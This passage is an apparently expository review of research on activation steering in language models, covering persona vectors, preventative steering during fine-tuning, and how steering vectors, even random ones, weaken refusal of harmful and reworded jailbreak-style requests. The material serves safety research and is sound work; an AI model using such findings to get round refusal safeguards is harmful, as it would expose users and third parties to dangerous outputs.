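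A different approach is to accept imperfect examples and clean the vector afterwards. Xenos and colleagues, whose vectors absorbed the topic of a skewed dataset, did this by comparing the target concept with all the others in the collection. Let $S_c$ be a matrix that records how far, and in which directions, the texts for concept $c$ spread out from the centre of the whole collection. For a target $t$ and $m$ other concepts, they compute

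$$A_t=S_t-\frac{r}{m}\sum_{c\neq t}S_c$$

and keep only the part of the steering vector that lies along the leading directions of $A_t$. Those are the directions in which texts about the target stand out more than other texts do, with $r$ setting how heavily to penalise shared variation.

On the skewed data, this reduced the vector's cosine with the topic from 0.849 to 0.071 and raised the steering score from 0.306 to 0.543, without any topic labels. The method also beat six other steering methods on four benchmarks in three models, but prompting the model for the concept still worked better on the benchmark with the most varied concepts. The method works because topics also vary within the other concepts, which shows that this variation is shared. It would not remove a confound that occurs only alongside the target, as refusal might in a contrast for harmlessness.

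Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, reweight the examples instead. They estimate how strongly training on each example would push the model towards text that expresses the concept, and give the most influential examples more weight. In tests on suppressing toxic language, one steering method reduced the share of Gemma 2 2B's continuations that were toxic from 34% to 9.5%, and its weighted version reduced it to 1.8%. Both versions lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 55% to 52%.

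The results for other concepts were mixed. When the goal was to make Llama 3.2 3B mention particular objects, applying weighting to a second steering method lowered its success rate from 25% to 3% and left the model barely able to predict ordinary text. Weighting also doesn't remove confounds. If the most harmless answers in a dataset are also the most polite, giving them more weight will add politeness to the vector along with harmlessness.

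## Persona vectors used during fine-tuning

The story vectors come from text about other people. Persona vectors come from a model's own answers while it plays a character with some trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced them in *Persona Vectors* (2025), for traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). The method starts from a plain description of the trait. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, applied it to seven traits in these steps:

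1. Write five system prompts that ask for the trait, five that ask for its opposite, and 20 questions likely to bring out the difference.
2. Have the model answer the questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Have another model score the answers from 0 to 100, and keep only coherent ones that show what the prompt asked for, with 50 as the cut-off.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of each answer, leaving out the prompts, and compute the difference-in-means vector at each layer.

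Step 3 removes answers in which the model ignored its instructions, but it doesn't remove confounds, because the judge checks only for the trait and for coherence. For example, the hallucination prompt tells the model to make up a plausible answer rather than admit uncertainty. A model that obeys will answer every question, while a truthful one will sometimes say that it can't. The hallucination vector therefore probably includes a general willingness to answer, and refusing a harmful request is another way of not answering.

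The choice of "opposite" prompt also varies between studies, which changes the direction. Wu and Henriksson contrasted hallucinating with being factual. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) used the neutral prompt "You are a helpful assistant" as the contrast for hallucination, evil and optimism, but asked for the opposite behaviour when they built the sycophancy vector.

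Persona vectors for different traits also overlap. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60, and steering towards nervousness also made answers more careless, by 18% of the main effect. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that removing the overlap by making all the trait vectors perpendicular made steering much less effective. At least some of the steering effect seems to come from what the vectors share.

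### Supplying a trait so that training doesn't have to

Researchers can suppress a trait by subtracting its vector while the model generates text. In preventative steering, they instead add the vector to the residual stream while fine-tuning the model on data that would teach it an unwanted trait, then remove it after training.

Fine-tuning changes the weights until the model's predictions fit the data. If the vector already makes the model sycophantic, the weights need to change less to fit sycophantic data, and the sycophancy that came from the vector disappears with it. As a rough model, let $s_0$ be the model's starting position along the trait's direction, $s^*$ the position that fits the training data best, and $c$ the amount that the vector supplies. Without steering, the weights have to learn a shift of $s^*-s_0$. With steering, they have to learn only $s^*-s_0-c$, so after the vector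 is gone the model ends up at

$$s_0+(s^*-s_0-c)=s^*-c.$$

Suppose a model's level of a trait starts at 0, and the model fits the fine-tuning data best at 6. If the persona vector adds 4 during training, the weights learn the other 2. If the vector adds 8, the weights learn $-2$, and the model has less of the trait than it started with once the vector is removed.

Grant and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 4,681 malicious answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's score for evil rose from 0 to 91.7 without steering, but only to 33.3 when they added the evil vector at strength 2, and to 2.8 at strength 9. The effect depended on which vector they added, since a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place and a sycophancy vector left 95%.

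The result no longer depends on the starting position $s_0$, so a given strength should leave the same amount of the trait whether or not the model had it beforehand. This was nearly true when Grant and colleagues began with a model that was already evil. Each strength lowered the final score nearly as much as it had for the ordinary model, with differences of at most 2.8 points. The formula also fits an experiment by Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They steered during training on medical data that don't encourage sycophancy or hallucination, and both traits fell from their usual low levels to about zero.

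The formula is too simple because it treats the trait as a position along one direction. After training at strength 2, once the vector was removed, the model's activations lay 7.0 units further from evil along the evil vector than the original model's did. Yet it scored 33.3 for evil, while the original model scored 0. Its remaining evil behavior must come from something that its average position along this vector doesn't capture.

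Experiments on the training signal also suggest that the evil vector matters but is not the whole trait. At each step, training computes a gradient, which gives the change in activations that would make the predictions fit better. On the malicious data, the gradient initially pushed activations towards evil, but adding the vector made it push away from evil. When Grant and colleagues forced the gradient to push away throughout one round of training, without adding any vector, the model scored 0.5 instead of 90.0. But when they deleted the part of the gradient along the evil vector, the model still scored 89.6, so training could evidently produce the behaviour without a direct push along that direction.

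*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a related method, in which a prompt asks for the unwanted trait during training and is then removed. Researchers usually explain both methods by saying that the prompt or vector already accounts for the trait in the data, which should make the trait easier to predict. Grant and colleagues found that prompts reduced the model's prediction error on the malicious answers, but the evil vector reduced it only at strengths up to 1. At higher strengths the error rose, even though the protection kept improving. In terms of the formula, the vector was then supplying more than the data required, and training had to offset the excess.

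### Capital letters and new facts

Preventative steering with the evil vector also interferes with learning patterns unrelated to evil, which should not happen if the vector contained only evil. Grant and colleagues tested this by putting all the malicious answers in the data in capital letters, which have nothing to do with evil. Without steering, 99.4% of the letters in the model's answers were capitals. The figure fell to 50.8% with the vector at strength 2 and to 11.5% at strength 3.

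*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering with several other ways of supplying or blocking a trait during training. It found a similar trade-off across nine training set-ups, with methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often preserving less of the wanted one.

The effects across traits are also lopsided. When a model was trained on sycophantic data, the evil vector at strength 5 lowered its sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2. When a model was trained on malicious data, the sycophancy vector at the same strength lowered its evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4. The two vectors have similar lengths and cosine similarity is symmetric, so simple overlap can't explain the difference. A vector's preventive effect also depends on the training data.

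Even so, preventative steering can be much less damaging than subtracting a vector afterwards. Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its original training. Ordinary fine-tuning brought its accuracy on them to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Subtracting the hallucination vector while the model answered returned hallucination to its original level but reduced accuracy to 37%. Preventative steering achieved the same reduction in hallucination and kept accuracy at 79%. It also preserved the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, while subtraction lowered it. They didn't test whether the model still refused harmful requests.

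### An audit of refusals

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, added that test in November. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourage either sycophancy or hallucination, while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. Then they removed the vector and measured how often each model helped with harmful requests from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and the unsafe half of XSTest.

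The table shows the results for hallucination. For comparison, the last column gives the HarmBench success rate after fine-tuning on the *sycophancy* data without steering.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, strength 0 | Strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 | After sycophancy data, strength 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% | 20% |
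| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% | 48% |

Steering made all three models much safer on HarmBench, but they kept hallucinating. Most of the safety gain came at strengths up to 1.25, where every model still scored above 96% for hallucination. StrongREJECT scores also fell, but XSTest scores didn't follow that trend. At the higher strengths, the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25–30% and 37–43% of XSTest's unsafe requests. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, and answers stayed coherent, so checking only those measures would not have revealed the change in refusals.

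The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9% while compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, success on HarmBench ended at its starting level, the StrongREJECT score improved by falling from 67% to 61%, and compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

All these figures come from single training runs without confidence intervals. In Llama, success on HarmBench fell to 14.5% at strength 2.25 and then rose to 22.0% at strength 3. The rise could be a real effect of too much steering or just variation between runs. The drops of 68 and 85 points in the Qwen models are much harder to attribute to chance, especially since they grew over a series of strengths. The smaller changes under sycophancy steering might not recur in a second run.

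### Entangled with refusal, or preventing damage?

Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. They also raise the possibility that the hallucination data damaged refusal on their own and that steering prevented much of that damage.

There is good evidence for the damage. Without steering, the same three models were far more willing to help with harmful requests after training on the hallucination data than after training on the sycophancy data. A plausible cause is that the hallucination data reward a model for answering questions when it would normally admit ignorance. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can weaken its refusal of harmful ones.

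The share of the improvement that is repair depends on how safe the models were before fine-tuning, but Tang and colleagues don't report HarmBench results for the original models. The sycophancy column gives a rough substitute. If the original Qwen2.5-7B helped with about 20% of the requests, repair would account for 52 of the 68 points. The other 16 would be an improvement on the original model, which repair can't explain. For Qwen2.5-14B, repair would account for only about half of the drop. But the sycophancy data may have damaged refusal too, in which case the original models were safer than this estimate and repair accounts for more of the drop.

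The two explanations are compatible, as the earlier formula shows when applied to willingness to answer instead of hallucination. The data can raise $s^*$ for that feature, which is the damage, and the vector can supply some of the same feature, which is the entanglement. Steering would then prevent the damage because the vector is entangled. Alternatively, a large vector may interfere with whatever the model learns from the data, as the evil vector did with capital letters.

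At first sight, the timing counts against general interference. If steering simply stopped the models from learning, hallucination should have declined along with harmful answers. But Grant and colleagues have a result that makes this argument much weaker. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on hallucinated answers in capital letters while adding the hallucination vector. The share of capitals fell from 99% to 65%, while hallucination fell only from 99.8 to 96.0. So a hallucination vector can suppress an unrelated lesson more than it suppresses hallucination. (They used strength 9, three times the highest in the audit, and a different layer, so weaker steering may be more selective.)

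In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) trained a hallucination direction on false answers to questions about common misconceptions. Steering Llama 3 away from that direction made it more truthful, but also more willing to answer harmful requests. If preventative steering also leaves a model shifted away from hallucination, we would expect the model to become less safe, but the audit found that it became safer. The most likely explanation is that "hallucination" covers two different errors here, being wrong about a popular myth and inventing an answer instead of admitting ignorance. Only the second clearly involves a choice between answering and declining.

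Other control vectors could separate entanglement from general interference:

| Vector added during fine-tuning | Training data | If entanglement is responsible | If general interference is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length | Hallucination data | Harmful answers stay common | Harmful answers become rare |
| Hallucination vector without its component along the refusal direction | Hallucination data | Harmful answers stay common | Harmful answers become rare |
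| Hallucination vector | Data that leave refusal intact | Refusal becomes stronger than in the original model | Refusal stays about the same |

The random vectors are the easiest test to run and probably the most useful. Adding the sycophancy vector to the hallucination data would also show whether a persona vector for a different trait works. The second row is harder to interpret because Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal, and removing one could leave others in the vector. For the third row, the medical data that Chen and Arditi used might work if training on it leaves refusal intact. Each test would need several training runs and the original models' scores.

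For now, some entanglement seems more likely than none. The way researchers build the hallucination vector gives a reason to expect it. Steering with the sycophancy vector also didn't reduce harmful answers on HarmBench in Qwen2.5-14B, even though the model gave them to 48% of requests, which left plenty of room for a reduction. But the audit doesn't show how large the entangled part is.

### Fifty-three traits, alone and in pairs

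Two traits are a small sample, whereas Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built persona vectors for 53 in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. The traits covered therapists' manner, general personality, primary-school teaching and work as an AI agent. They added each vector while the model generated answers, without any fine-tuning. They called a trait "natural" if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 for it without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it "steerable" if the model started below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. Traits were "intractable" if they didn't respond to steering or the method couldn't produce examples of them.

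In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and five were intractable, and the model refused to write examples for one more, evil. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Hyperbole was the most steerable trait in both.

Part of the difference between natural and steerable traits comes from the scale, since a trait that starts at 95 can't gain more than 5 points, so the difference doesn't by itself show that the two are built into a model in different ways. Subtracting the vectors would be a fairer test, but Zeng and colleagues didn't do this systematically. "Intractable" also describes a limit of the method rather than the model. When they took an evil vector from a version of gpt-oss-20b with weaker safety training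 and applied it to the original model, it raised that model's average evil score to as much as 61.6. Where the original model still refused, it often did so partway through its written reasoning.

They then steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 64 pairs, both traits stayed strong. In 67, one trait stayed strong while the other lost more than 20 points compared with steering towards it alone. In the other 40, both traits lost more than 20 points. The losses were concentrated in pairs of steerable traits:

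| Pair | Both traits survive | One survives | Both decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

If each vector moved one independent concept and the effects added up, all 171 pairs would be in the first column. Most aren't, but some failures are unsurprising. The list includes optimistic and sombre, and it is hard to write an answer that is strongly both. Adding two vectors at full strength also moves the activations further from their normal range, which could spoil an answer whatever the vectors represent. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that answers express the traits less well and become less coherent as researchers combine more vectors. Measuring interference between *concepts* would require a control that replaces one vector in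 each pair with a random vector of the same length. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't include one.

### The same persona from a prompt and from a vector

For personality traits, steering with a persona vector often has much the same effect as using the prompts it came from. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports average trait scores of 90.8 for steering and 87.9 for prompting. For imitating public figures, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting, presumably because a vector can't easily supply facts about a person.

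Models with similar trait scores can behave very differently in other ways. In *Persona Non Grata* (April 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues gave models a neutral baseline and 24 personas defined by high or low levels of five standard personality traits. They set each persona either with a short description in the system prompt or with vectors made from 200 contrasting pairs per trait. For personas with several traits, they added the vectors. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

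| Model | Persona set by prompt | Persona set by vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

The most striking case was a conscientious and agreeable persona. Llama gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time when Li and colleagues described this persona in a prompt and 81.8% when they produced it with vectors, the highest rate for any steered persona in that model. The gap remained when they matched how strongly the two methods expressed the persona on harmless requests, so the vectors weren't simply producing a stronger version of it. A careless persona, by contrast, led to more unsafe answers when prompted (41.4%) than when steered (29.5%).

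Li and colleagues found that, of the five trait vectors, the one for conscientiousness pointed most strongly away from Llama's refusal direction. This makes sense if the conscientious examples mostly show somebody finishing a task thoroughly and the careless ones show somebody leaving it undone. Steering with a vector from that contrast could make the model more likely to complete any task, including a harmful one, whereas a prompt describing a conscientious person also conveys that such people follow rules. Steering and prompting produce different internal states. At the layers most relevant to safety, activations under two kinds of persona prompt had cosines of 0.83 to 0.92 with each other, while those under steering and prompting had cosines of only 0.11 to 0.20.

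This explanation applies only to some models. The reversal also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, where 60% of the conscientious and agreeable persona's answers were unsafe. It did not clearly appear in a similar model called QwQ. In Gemma and the larger Qwen3.5 model, it made little difference which persona the vectors expressed.

Even in Llama, the average steered persona gave unsafe answers 61.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the model without a persona. Because so many different traits weakened refusal, some of the effect may come from disturbing the activations in any direction. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect is specific to conscientiousness.

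## What else changes when one behaviour is steered

The conscientiousness vector that made Llama answer harmful requests clearly wasn't selective, but we can't tell from one side effect how common such effects are or what causes them. Since 2025, several studies have measured side effects more systematically. Unlike the fine-tuning audit of persona vectors, they keep the vector in place while the model answers.

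The broadest set of measurements comes from a benchmark that appeared in 2025 as SteeringControl, with 17 datasets. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, describe a later version with 18 datasets and a new name. They steer three behaviours, by suppressing refusal, reducing hallucination and reducing bias. They then measure those three along with several they never steer:

- social behaviours, such as sycophancy, favouring certain brands and prolonging conversations unnecessarily
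- reasoning
- honesty about facts and about a user's stated opinions
- moral and political judgements

Let $y_d$ be a model's score on dataset $d$ without steering, from 0 to 1, and $y'_d$ its score with steering. Effectiveness is the average, over the datasets for the steered behaviour, of

$$\frac{y'_d-y_d}{1-y_d},$$

so raising a score from 0.8 to 0.9 closes half of the remaining gap and counts as 50%. Entanglement covers the $n$ datasets for all other behaviours:

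$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_d (y'_d-y_d)^2}.$$

Entanglement is about 9.5% if steering changes one of ten other datasets by 30 points and leaves the rest unchanged, or if it changes all ten by 9.5 points. Improvements count as much as damage, which is right for a test of selectivity. Chance variation also raises the score, so even a perfectly selective vector would rarely score zero.

### Same target, different side effects

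Siu and colleagues compared five steering methods. Two remove a difference-in-means direction from the activations, and the other three add a vector from contrastive activation addition or principal components. They searched for a layer and strength for each method, discarding settings that changed predictions on ordinary instructions too much.

Llama-3.1-8B had the largest side effects. Entanglement with social behaviours and moral and political judgements exceeded 10% in Llama, compared with about 5% in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The largest drop in a social behaviour score was 76%.

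No method was best throughout. For suppressing refusal, the two removal methods had ratios of effectiveness to entanglement between 4.6 and 9.7, while the three addition methods never exceeded 0.9. For reducing bias, one of the principal-component methods had ratios above 7 in two models. But no method closed as much as 20% of the gap on bias, so a ratio of 7 means side effects averaged less than 3 points. With numbers this small, chance could change the ratio a lot.

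Suppressing refusal consistently made social behaviours worse, including sycophancy. This may be partly because disagreeing with a user and declining a request are both ways of not going along with someone. Steering against hallucination also changed how often models agreed with left-leaning statements, by up to 28% towards the left and 25% towards the right. Steering models not to contradict a text they had been given moved Gemma left and Llama right. If the examples used to build the vectors had a political slant, we would expect both models to move the same way, so the opposite shifts suggest that the cause lies at least partly in the models.

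Two methods of steering Llama against invented facts had similar effects on the target behaviour but opposite side effects. Contrastive activation addition and a principal-component vector both improved accuracy by roughly 50%, but Llama contradicted the texts it was given more often with contrastive activation addition and less often with the principal-component vector. The methods also apply their vectors at different tokens, so the vectors themselves may not be the only cause of this difference.

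Removing the filter on settings often more than doubled entanglement. Applying the vector only to prompts that resemble the target kept entanglement lower for refusal and hallucination, without making steering less effective. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't make the vector itself more selective, because the vector is simply not applied to most other prompts.

Siu and colleagues call their analysis descriptive. They suggest that overlapping feature directions (superposition) may be the cause, but they don't test it.

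### Ordinary vectors and harmful requests

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, proposed and tested a more specific cause. They used contrastive activation addition to build vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, none explicitly about refusal. They then measured how often six models gave unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests, each worded plainly and in two ways meant to get past refusals.

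Compared with no steering, steering raised the rate of unsafe answers by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the behaviour. The largest changes came with the reworded requests, where increases often exceeded 30 points. With plain requests, the change was typically less than 15 points.

It was hard to predict from a behaviour's name how steering toward it would affect safety. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made models less safe, as one might guess, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them safer. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also made models safer, and it made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

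Li and colleagues attribute these effects to overlap with the refusal direction. If a vector points partly away from refusal, adding it should make the model refuse less. They tested this by correlating each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with the increase in unsafe answers per unit of steering strength. For one of the rewordings, the correlation was between $-0.92$ and $-0.95$ in five of the six models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a cosine 0.1 lower went with an increase in unsafe answers about 12.5 points larger per unit of strength. The smallest model showed no correlation for that rewording ($r=0.15$) but a strong one for plain requests and for the other rewording.

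These are strong correlations, though each rests on only nine vectors. Li and colleagues therefore removed each vector's component along the refusal direction before steering. If that component caused the side effect, removing it should have eliminated most of the change in unsafe answers. In the five larger models, the average size of the change fell by only 15 to 25%. In Qwen2.5-14B, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points for one of the rewordings.

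Overlap predicts the side effect well but accounts for little of it. Li and colleagues point out that refusal may depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found. If five perpendicular directions contributed equally to refusal, and a vector pointing away from one pointed equally far away from the other four, the cosine with any one direction would predict the side effect perfectly, but removing that direction would eliminate only a fifth of it. Li and colleagues also suggest that later layers may rebuild the removed component.

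Some vectors may also change other behaviours by affecting the opening words of an answer. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, built a vector that made models answer in JSON, a format for structured data. It raised the share of valid JSON answers in three models from 61–69% to 69–81%, but it also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. They argue that this kind of steering makes refusals less likely in the first few tokens, after which the model tends to continue as it began. For example, an answer can't begin with both a curly bracket and "I'm sorry". On this account, two behaviours can interfere because they require different openings, even if the model represents them separately.

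### Random vectors weaken refusal too

The strongest alternative explanation is that refusal is fragile and a large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt it. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models with random vectors. In the paper's first version, this raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to between 2 and 27%, depending on the model and the prompt. The revised version gives 1 to 13%. Gentler steering may explain some of the difference, because the first version used vectors up to 2 times the length of the average activation, while two of the revised tests used 0.5 and 0.75 times that average.

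Korznikov and colleagues also steered with directions from a sparse autoencoder. These raised the rate of harmful answers by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors of the same length did. The most disruptive directions included "brand identity" and "providing a list of options". The 30 most disruptive had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction. For comparison, a random vector in a 4,096-dimensional space, like Llama-3.1-8B's, typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative, with any given direction.

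A side effect on refusal therefore does not by itself show that two concepts share a direction. For plain requests, random vectors can produce changes as large as most of those Li and colleagues measured, although the models and steering strengths differ. General disruption might also explain some of the decreases, since random directions made Qwen safer when Scherbakov and colleagues tested them against adversarial strings.

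General disruption can't easily explain everything Li and colleagues found. There is no reason to expect the effect of a random disturbance to correlate with the cosine to the refusal direction. Subtracting their vectors also had roughly the opposite effect to adding them, whereas general disruption should weaken refusal either way. Overlap and disruption probably both contribute.

Random vectors don't always have much effect. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector to them, and rotating them within a random plane had little or no effect in five of six models. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, from a single run, that random directions caused no systematic change in how often models declined to answer.

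In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, one random direction lowered the measured share of "social" outputs by 6.6 and 7.8 points at two of the tested strengths. The direction built for that category still had a much larger effect. At the higher of the two strengths, it raised the share by 34 points relative to the random direction, and reversing it lowered the share by 25. The effect of a random direction evidently depends on the model, the behaviour and the strength, so a figure from one experiment can't serve as the control for another.

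### A control for shared directions

A proper control must separate the effect of a vector's direction from the effect of its length. Steering a model with $v$ changes the target behaviour by $T(v)$ and produces a side effect $S(v)$. The first comparison is between $S(v)$ and $S(u)$, where $u$ is a random vector of the same length. Many random vectors are better than one because they show how much side effects vary by chance.

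*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports an unusually thorough version of this comparison, but for the target behaviour. Across 109 combinations of settings, contrastive vectors increased the target behaviour by an average of 0.124, while random vectors of equal length increased it by 0.001. Vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels also had almost no effect, as did vectors chosen to disrupt predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the contrastive ones did. This is good evidence that the direction of the contrastive vectors matters, but it doesn't show that they represent the intended concept. The paper also cautions that the direction need not be unique.

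In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), contrastive vectors had an average effect of 4.94 standardised units with the original answer format, after adjustment for five random vectors of equal length. When the answers were reversed, the average effect was zero. The vectors may have pushed models towards a particular answer label as well as towards the behaviour, so that the two effects cancelled when the answers were reversed.

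Side effects should be compared at the same *target* effect, because otherwise a smaller side effect could just mean weaker steering. Random vectors barely affect the target, so they can't be used for this. The second comparison therefore uses $v_\perp$, the original vector without its component along the suspected shared direction. It scales $v_\perp$ by a strength $\beta$ that makes the target effects equal, $T(\beta v_\perp)=T(v)$, and then compares the side effects $S(\beta v_\perp)$ and $S(v)$.

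| Side effect of $v$ compared with random vectors | After removing the overlap | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | Any result | General disruption |
| Larger | The target effect survives and the side effect disappears | The vector mixes two separable components |
| Larger | Both effects disappear | The two behaviours depend on a shared direction |
| Larger | Both effects survive | Another direction, or competition between outputs |

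The second and third rows are easy to confuse. If removing the overlap eliminates the side effect but the target effect survives, the model can express one concept without the other. The side effect then comes from the vector, not from a direction the two concepts share.

Each study covers only part of this control. Korznikov and colleagues used random vectors of equal length but didn't remove any overlap. Li and colleagues removed the overlap but didn't compare against random vectors or check whether the target effect survived.

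### Removing a direction found by search

A follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), comes closest to the second comparison. Li and Kasneci searched for a direction whose removal from a steering vector would restore refusal of harmful requests. With the edited vector, the model's answers to prompts about the target behaviour had to stay close to those it gave with the original vector, and it could not refuse more harmless requests than it did without steering. They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on harmful requests, both plain and reworded in six ways.

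The first four columns of figures show average rates of unsafe answers. The last column shows the new vector's effect on the target as a share of the original vector's effect.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Standard refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed | Target effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 105% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
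| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 113% |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid only 13 to 45% of the increase in unsafe answers, while removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it or more. The target effect mostly survived, which fits the second row of the control table. In Qwen2.5-14B, however, the target effect fell to around 75% when the researchers added the vector, so weaker steering may explain part of that model's improvement. Li and Kasneci conclude that the component that weakens refusal is largely separable from the one that produces the intended behaviour.

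There is a catch, because removing a learned direction can also *add* something. Suppose that $v$ has length 1 and no overlap at all with a refusal direction $d$. Let the learned direction be $r=0.30\,v-0.95\,d$. Removing it gives

$$v-(v\cdot r)\,r\approx 0.91\,v+0.29\,d.$$

The new vector keeps 91% of the original and now also pushes towards refusal. It would make a model safer even though the original vector contained nothing that weakened refusal.

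The search can add a push towards refusal, as an experiment on Llama's corrigibility vector shows. The original vector slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests, but when Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints, the new vector raised them by 50 points. With the constraints in place, these refusals never averaged more than 3.2 points above their level without steering, so any added push was probably much smaller.

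Reversing the vectors provides a further check. The next table gives the change in unsafe answers, in percentage points, for one of the rewordings.

| Model | Original vector subtracted | Original vector added | New vector subtracted | New vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | -13.1 | +24.1 | -20.9 | -7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | -7.3 | +21.4 | -12.6 | -2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +6.8 | +26.5 | -3.8 | +0.1 |

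Half the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting a vector measures the part of its effect that depends on its sign. Removing the learned direction cut this part from 18.6 to 6.6 points in the smaller Qwen model, from 14.4 to 5.1 in the larger one and from 9.9 to 2.0 in Llama. The original vectors therefore seemed to contain a component that pushed away from refusal, and the search removed most of it.

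But the new vectors also made both Qwen models safer whether the researchers added or subtracted them. A fixed push towards refusal can't explain this, because subtracting the vector would reverse the push. The new vectors may disrupt whatever makes the reworded requests effective, as random directions seemed to do with the adversarial strings. Random vectors of equal length would test this, but the main comparison doesn't include them.

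Adding the original vector to Llama and subtracting it both made the model less safe, as we would expect if steering disrupted the model generally. But these figures are averages over three vectors, and Llama's rate of unsafe answers was already close to zero, so it had little room to fall. If one vector pointed towards refusal and another away from it, the average rate would rise whether the vectors were added or subtracted, even without general disruption. Testing each vector separately, on requests that Llama answers about half the time without steering, would distinguish the two explanations.

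## Whether a steering vector is stable and unique

A vector with no side effects could still depend on the particular examples it came from, or be one of many vectors that work equally well. For the story-based vectors, separate halves of the collection gave nearly the same vector, so the average is reproducible. The individual examples may still disagree with that average, and their agreement matters for steering.

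### Steering one question at a time

Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured effects on individual questions. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a single behaviour or opinion. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour, and measured how this difference changed as they varied the steering strength from -1.5 to 1.5. They call the slope of this change "steerability". A slope of 2 means each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the answer that shows the behaviour by $e^2\approx7.4$, and a negative slope means steering towards the behaviour lowers those odds.

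In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Although "A" and "B" marked the behaviour equally often in the examples, the corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was "B", and a self-awareness vector worked better when the self-aware answer was "A". Balancing the letters removes them from the average difference, but the model's response to the vector evidently still depends on which letter is the desired answer.

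Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, but they compared only two models. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that their effectiveness varied substantially.

The vectors carried over fairly well to prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, but less well when the new prompt changed the unsteered model's behaviour a lot. This is awkward because people usually steer a model to produce behaviour it doesn't normally show.

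Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), examined why steering works much better on some datasets than on others. He built vectors for 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 pairs for each, and tested them on 500 other questions. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

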